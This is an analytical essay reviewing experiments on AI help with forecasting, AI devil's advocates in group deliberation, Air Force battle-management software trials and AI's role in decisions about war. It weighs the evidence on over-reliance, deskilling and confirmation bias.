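Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) report the largest test of AI help with forecasting in *AI-Augmented Predictions*. In November 2023 they asked online participants to forecast six numbers, including the rouble's exchange rate and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December. The final sample was 991 people, all of whom had a chatbot.

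One group used a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot instructed to reason like a superforecaster, starting from base rates and often giving a range. Another group used the same model, instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group used an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts. The table shows the average error, where lower is better, scaled so that the six questions are comparable.

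| | Weak model, no forecasts | Careful assistant | Deliberately biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Median of each group, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Both assistants helped, cutting the average error by 24 and 28 percent. Surprisingly, the biased assistant did as well as the careful one, largely because of one question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, which many people seem to have confused with Bitcoin's price. The careful assistant did better when that question was excluded, but the researchers decided to exclude it only after seeing the data.

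Even then, the biased assistant helped people more than the weak model did. When asked directly about the migrants, it overshot the true figure by 471 percent, but the people who used it did about as well on that question as the control group, so they must have discounted much of what it told them. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model helps people think, whatever number the model proposes.

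The experiment can't show that an assistant is better than none, because it had no unaided group. It does suggest a possible risk in relying on many advisers who use the same system. A group's median is usually more accurate than most of its members, because their errors partly cancel out. The median of the group with the biased assistant was much worse than the control group's once the Bitcoin question was removed, perhaps because the assistant pushed everyone the same way. With that question included, that group had the best median, so Schoenegger and colleagues draw no firm conclusion.

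A smaller, newer study did include people working without AI. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, put volunteers in teams of three and had each person forecast questions from Polymarket, a betting site. Ming reports Brier scores multiplied by 100. Lower is better, and answering "50 percent" every time scores 25. The 35 people without AI averaged 14.7, the models working alone averaged 5.5, and the betting market scored 3.5.

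Ming sorted the 42 people with AI into three types according to how they had used it.

- 24 mostly adopted the model's answer and scored 10.4.
- Nine used the model to check a guess they had already made and scored 31.7, worse than if they had answered "50 percent" throughout.
- Nine argued back and forth with the model and scored 3.8, close to the market.

Weighted by the number of people, these scores average about 13.6 for everyone with AI, barely better than for people without it.

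A leader with a plan would be most likely to use AI as the nine checkers did, so their result is alarming, but it may not hold up. Ming calls the study a pilot and did not assign anyone to a type, so differences between the people may explain the differences in their scores. Those who argued with the model were far more curious and intellectually humble than the other AI users. Among people without AI, humility strongly predicted accuracy, so those who argued with the model might have forecast well without it.

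### Devil's advocates in groups

Cabinets discuss their decisions, so AI that intervenes in a discussion is more relevant to decisions about war than AI that helps a lone forecaster. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three discuss three job candidates by text chat and choose the best. Each member had some facts that the whole group shared and some that nobody else had, and each member's facts pointed to a different candidate. A group could identify the best one only by pooling its private facts. Government agencies face the same problem when each holds part of the evidence about a rival.

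In two thirds of the groups, a language model followed the chat. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or, if the group seemed to be agreeing too soon, argue for another candidate. It wasn't told which candidate was best. All three members chose correctly in 15 of the 46 groups without the model (33 percent) and in 52 of the 92 groups with it (57 percent).

This is the best evidence so far that a machine can improve a group's decision without knowing the answer. But a group counted as correct only if all three members were right, and the model made unanimity much more likely, so some of the gain may come from persuading the last member when two were already right. Groups that shared one facilitator revealed more private facts about the best candidate, 2.3 on average compared with 1.7, which suggests that they also learned more. When each member had a private facilitator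 instead, the increase was too small to rule out chance. Córdova and colleagues used all three interventions together, so the separate effect of the devil's advocate is unknown.

The members of these groups were equals and had no preferred option to defend. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied 24 unequal groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" who disagreed with them. In one version, an AI posted its own counterarguments, usually as questions. In the other, the junior could also send objections privately to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own.

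The AI's own counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible and people more satisfied. The private channel increased the juniors' participation but made them feel less safe and less satisfied, although Lee and colleagues had expected the disguise to protect them. The study measured how people felt and how much they took part, but not whether the groups decided well. A foreign minister who doubts an invasion might welcome a machine that raises the doubt for him, but his colleagues might find it easier to ignore a doubt that no minister has openly raised.

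A junior participant in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) said an AI devil's advocate made them feel less alone in disagreeing. Another thought the group might as well save its energy and do without the AI if the decision was the same either way.

### The 97 percent figure

The US Air Force has produced some evidence in favour of AI planning. In 2025 it ran a series of short trials called DASH, in which software developers and military operators worked together on battle-management tools. For the third trial, six company teams and an Air Force team built software that proposed courses of action in a simulated battle, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain tried it.

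Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the Air Force's own account. Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work, said that the software produced plans in under a minute and that the best software reached 97 percent "viability and tactical validity". People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their options counted as viable.

This compares the best machines with typical people. Henley doesn't report how the average tool did, how many plans the figures cover, who judged the plans or whether the judges knew which ones came from machines.

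Ohlund said that the software considered risk, fuel, time limits, routes and the mix of forces. If the judges used similar criteria to decide whether a plan was "viable", the score largely measured whether the plan could be carried out, and a computer can check fuel and distances far more thoroughly than a person with 19 minutes. Such checks would help a commander, but an invasion plan could pass all of them and still depend on the enemy surrendering in three days.

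*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, in The War Zone, cites Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force as saying that in the previous trial, DASH-2, software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. But not all of the software's options were viable. He said it might miss something as obvious as cloud when choosing an infrared-guided weapon. In DASH-3, operators had to add the weather by hand because the simulation couldn't fully include it, so the 97 percent figure is weak evidence that developers had solved this problem.

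In one case during DASH-2, according to the U.S. Department of War, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. One fault therefore caused at least two thirds of that system's bad recommendations. Such a fault is easy to repair once found, but until then, ten options from the system may all contain the same mistake.

The trials have since moved towards problems that more closely resemble political decisions. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that operators will face ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Henley gives no viability scores, and it is unclear what such a score would mean for problems of this kind.

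### Sharper intuition or lost judgment

The philosopher Karina Vold argues that AI could help the senior officers who advise a government on whether to fight. She draws on interviews with 30 current and former NATO commanders and staff officers, which found that they rely heavily on intuition. Vold thinks AI should sharpen that intuition instead of overriding it. A system could reduce the number of plans a staff has to develop, help officers picture how a campaign might unfold, and use a wearable device to warn commanders when they need sleep. She thinks much of the necessary data already exists. She doesn't endorse using such systems, and leaves it to others to weigh the benefits against the risks.

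Her proposal about fatigue is the easiest to defend because it doesn't require forecasting the war. The proposal to reduce the number of plans could hinder the search for alternatives. In October 1962, President Kennedy's advisers first leaned towards an air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the naval blockade he eventually chose gained support only after days of argument. A system that ranked the options on the first morning and discarded the weaker ones might have eliminated the blockade.

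The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that people develop reliable intuition only where events follow regular patterns and they get enough feedback to learn those patterns. A commander may have learned in exercises how long it takes to move a brigade, but hardly anyone has repeated experience of deciding to start a war.

Holmes and Wheeler hope that AI could help leaders notice an adversary's fear. They want it to complement leaders in a nuclear crisis, not replace them, and they want leaders to recognise that their own moves may have caused that fear. An AI system could describe how a planned exercise would look to a government that expects an attack, which NATO's planners needed in 1983.

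*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop run by the European Leadership Network, a think tank, where military advisers, behavioural scientists and others played through a nuclear crisis. Many participants assumed before the simulation began that any conciliatory signal would be a trick. People could use help in judging a rival's intentions, but it is less clear that a language model would judge them better. A model trained on a country's own commentary about its enemy may repeat that country's suspicions, and one that wrongly describes an adversary as frightened could make a leader too trusting.

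Sarah Logan is more pessimistic about AI's effect on the analysts who brief leaders. In *Tell me what you don't know* (2024) she argues that language models could worsen known failings of intelligence analysis. An analyst's hardest task is often to notice what the files don't contain, such as any report from inside the enemy's cabinet. A model produces its answer from the text it has, and a fluent answer can hide the gap. Asking the model what evidence is missing would help with gaps that analysts elsewhere have written about, but probably not with a new kind of deception.

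Renic's objection would hold even if the machine were accurate. He fears that AI will crowd out the moral and political wisdom needed to decide on war, which people acquire partly by making hard judgments themselves. Medicine offers some evidence that skills can fade in this way. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 22 percent of patients, down from 28 percent before AI was introduced. The study was observational, so other changes may explain some of the drop.

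Those doctors could lose their skill because they had built it through weekly practice. Leaders have no such practice in deciding on war, which weakens the analogy. Renic's worry applies more to staff, who write assessments all the time, and to systems that produce a conclusion for them. A tool that only asked questions might give its users more practice in judgment.

### Five conditions

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that safety depends on how armed forces test a system, train its users and design the organisation around it, and that putting a person in front of the machine is not enough. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer does better without their input. The Navy has evidence from a great many launches, but no government has comparable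 evidence for decisions to go to war. Whether a corrective system would reduce errors of judgment about war probably depends on five features of its design.

If ministers write down their own estimates before seeing the AI's, everyone can see how far the advice moved them. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants give a forecast and their confidence in it, may then see advice, and then give a final forecast. The first forecast counts for a quarter of the points, so participants have a reason to take it seriously.

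*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, including making them decide first. Together, these reduced over-reliance on the advice more than explanations did. Ming's nine checkers are evidence against deciding first, since they had already made a guess and did worst of all. The two results may be compatible if the harm comes from asking the AI to confirm a guess rather than to find its flaws.

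Suppose a minister and a machine are each right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they are right 84 percent of the times they agree, but if the machine has learned the minister's errors, they always agree and are right only 70 percent of the time. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) uses this principle. A person and a machine answer a question separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. With unrelated errors and everyone right 70 percent of the time, this procedure would be right 78 percent of the time. If the machine copies the first person, the second person is never consulted and accuracy stays at 70 percent.

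*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) found that reviewing each other's work improved language models' forecasts only when the models were different. A ministry would therefore probably gain little from having three copies of one model debate a plan. The danger that one model's errors spread to everyone who uses it may depend on who those users are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found no sign that language models' biases had passed into the forecasts of the Metaculus community. But that community consists of experienced forecasters who care about calibration, and the researchers did not assign AI use at random.

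There is little evidence that showing an AI's uncertainty helps to check human bias. Schoenegger's trial included a careful assistant that often gave a range and a biased one that was overconfident, but their instructions also differed in other ways, so the trial can't isolate the effect of showing uncertainty. Displaying uncertainty can even increase trust in a weak forecast. Participants in the nuclear workshop thought that clear graphics, some with confidence intervals, made the software's output seem more credible even when they couldn't tell how it had reached its conclusions. A plain sentence naming the assumption most likely to be wrong might work better than a shaded band on a chart, although nobody seems to have compared the two in a crisis exercise.

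The group experiments suggest that a machine can keep an alternative under discussion, but people can still ignore it. A stronger rule would require the leader's staff to answer the machine's best objection in writing. If the objection was that the enemy would fight on after losing its capital, the staff would have to explain why the enemy wouldn't. Their answers would also create a record that officials could not easily explain away if the war went badly. None of the group experiments tested a rule like this.

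The adjustments that helped Mandel's analysts needed only the analysts' own numbers, but correcting a staff's habitual overconfidence requires a record of how its earlier judgments turned out. Wars are too rare to provide that record. A war plan, however, contains many smaller predictions that can be checked before any fighting, such as when ammunition will arrive and how quickly reservists will report. A staff that gets a third of these wrong has learned something about how reliable its other estimates are, though its accuracy on delivery dates would reveal little about how well it judges the enemy's will to fight.

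### Whether leaders would use it

In the nuclear workshop, each group played the same crisis three times. The second round added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption, and the third also included software that warned where bias might enter the discussion. Pogrebna and Paul don't report a measured effect of the warnings. Every group played the rounds in the same order, so any improvement could have come from practice.

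They do report that people trusted the software selectively. When its output matched what a group expected, the group took it as support, and one participant said, "It confirmed what we were already thinking". Groups tended to set aside output that contradicted them. These are impressions from one workshop, but they matter because a system meant to correct its users is useful mainly when its output contradicts them.

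People also seem to dislike the tools that make them think hardest. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Ming gave 30 other people a model that asked questions and refused to give answers, and they rated their satisfaction at about one or two out of ten. The group did not forecast well overall, although a larger share of its members argued productively with the model than in the main study.

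DASH-3 suggests that users like software that gives them a plan to build on. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an American officer who took part, was sceptical at first but came to trust it. An agency that buys what its users like will therefore tend to buy software that writes plans, and companies will have little reason to build software that looks for flaws in those plans.

Ming's results suggest that the people who gain most from arguing with a machine are already humble and curious. The reckless rulers McDermott describes, who choose advisers for loyalty, lack both traits and would probably have the tool adjusted or switched off. The tool may do more good for a leader who is undecided, or for the staff who draft the options before the leader prefers one.

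A law could require the staff to run the system and print its strongest objection on the first page of the briefing, but it could not make the leader take the objection seriously. Cyrus Vance missed the meeting where President Carter chose the rescue mission in Iran. He gave Carter and his advisers his objections in person a few days later, but the mission went ahead and failed.
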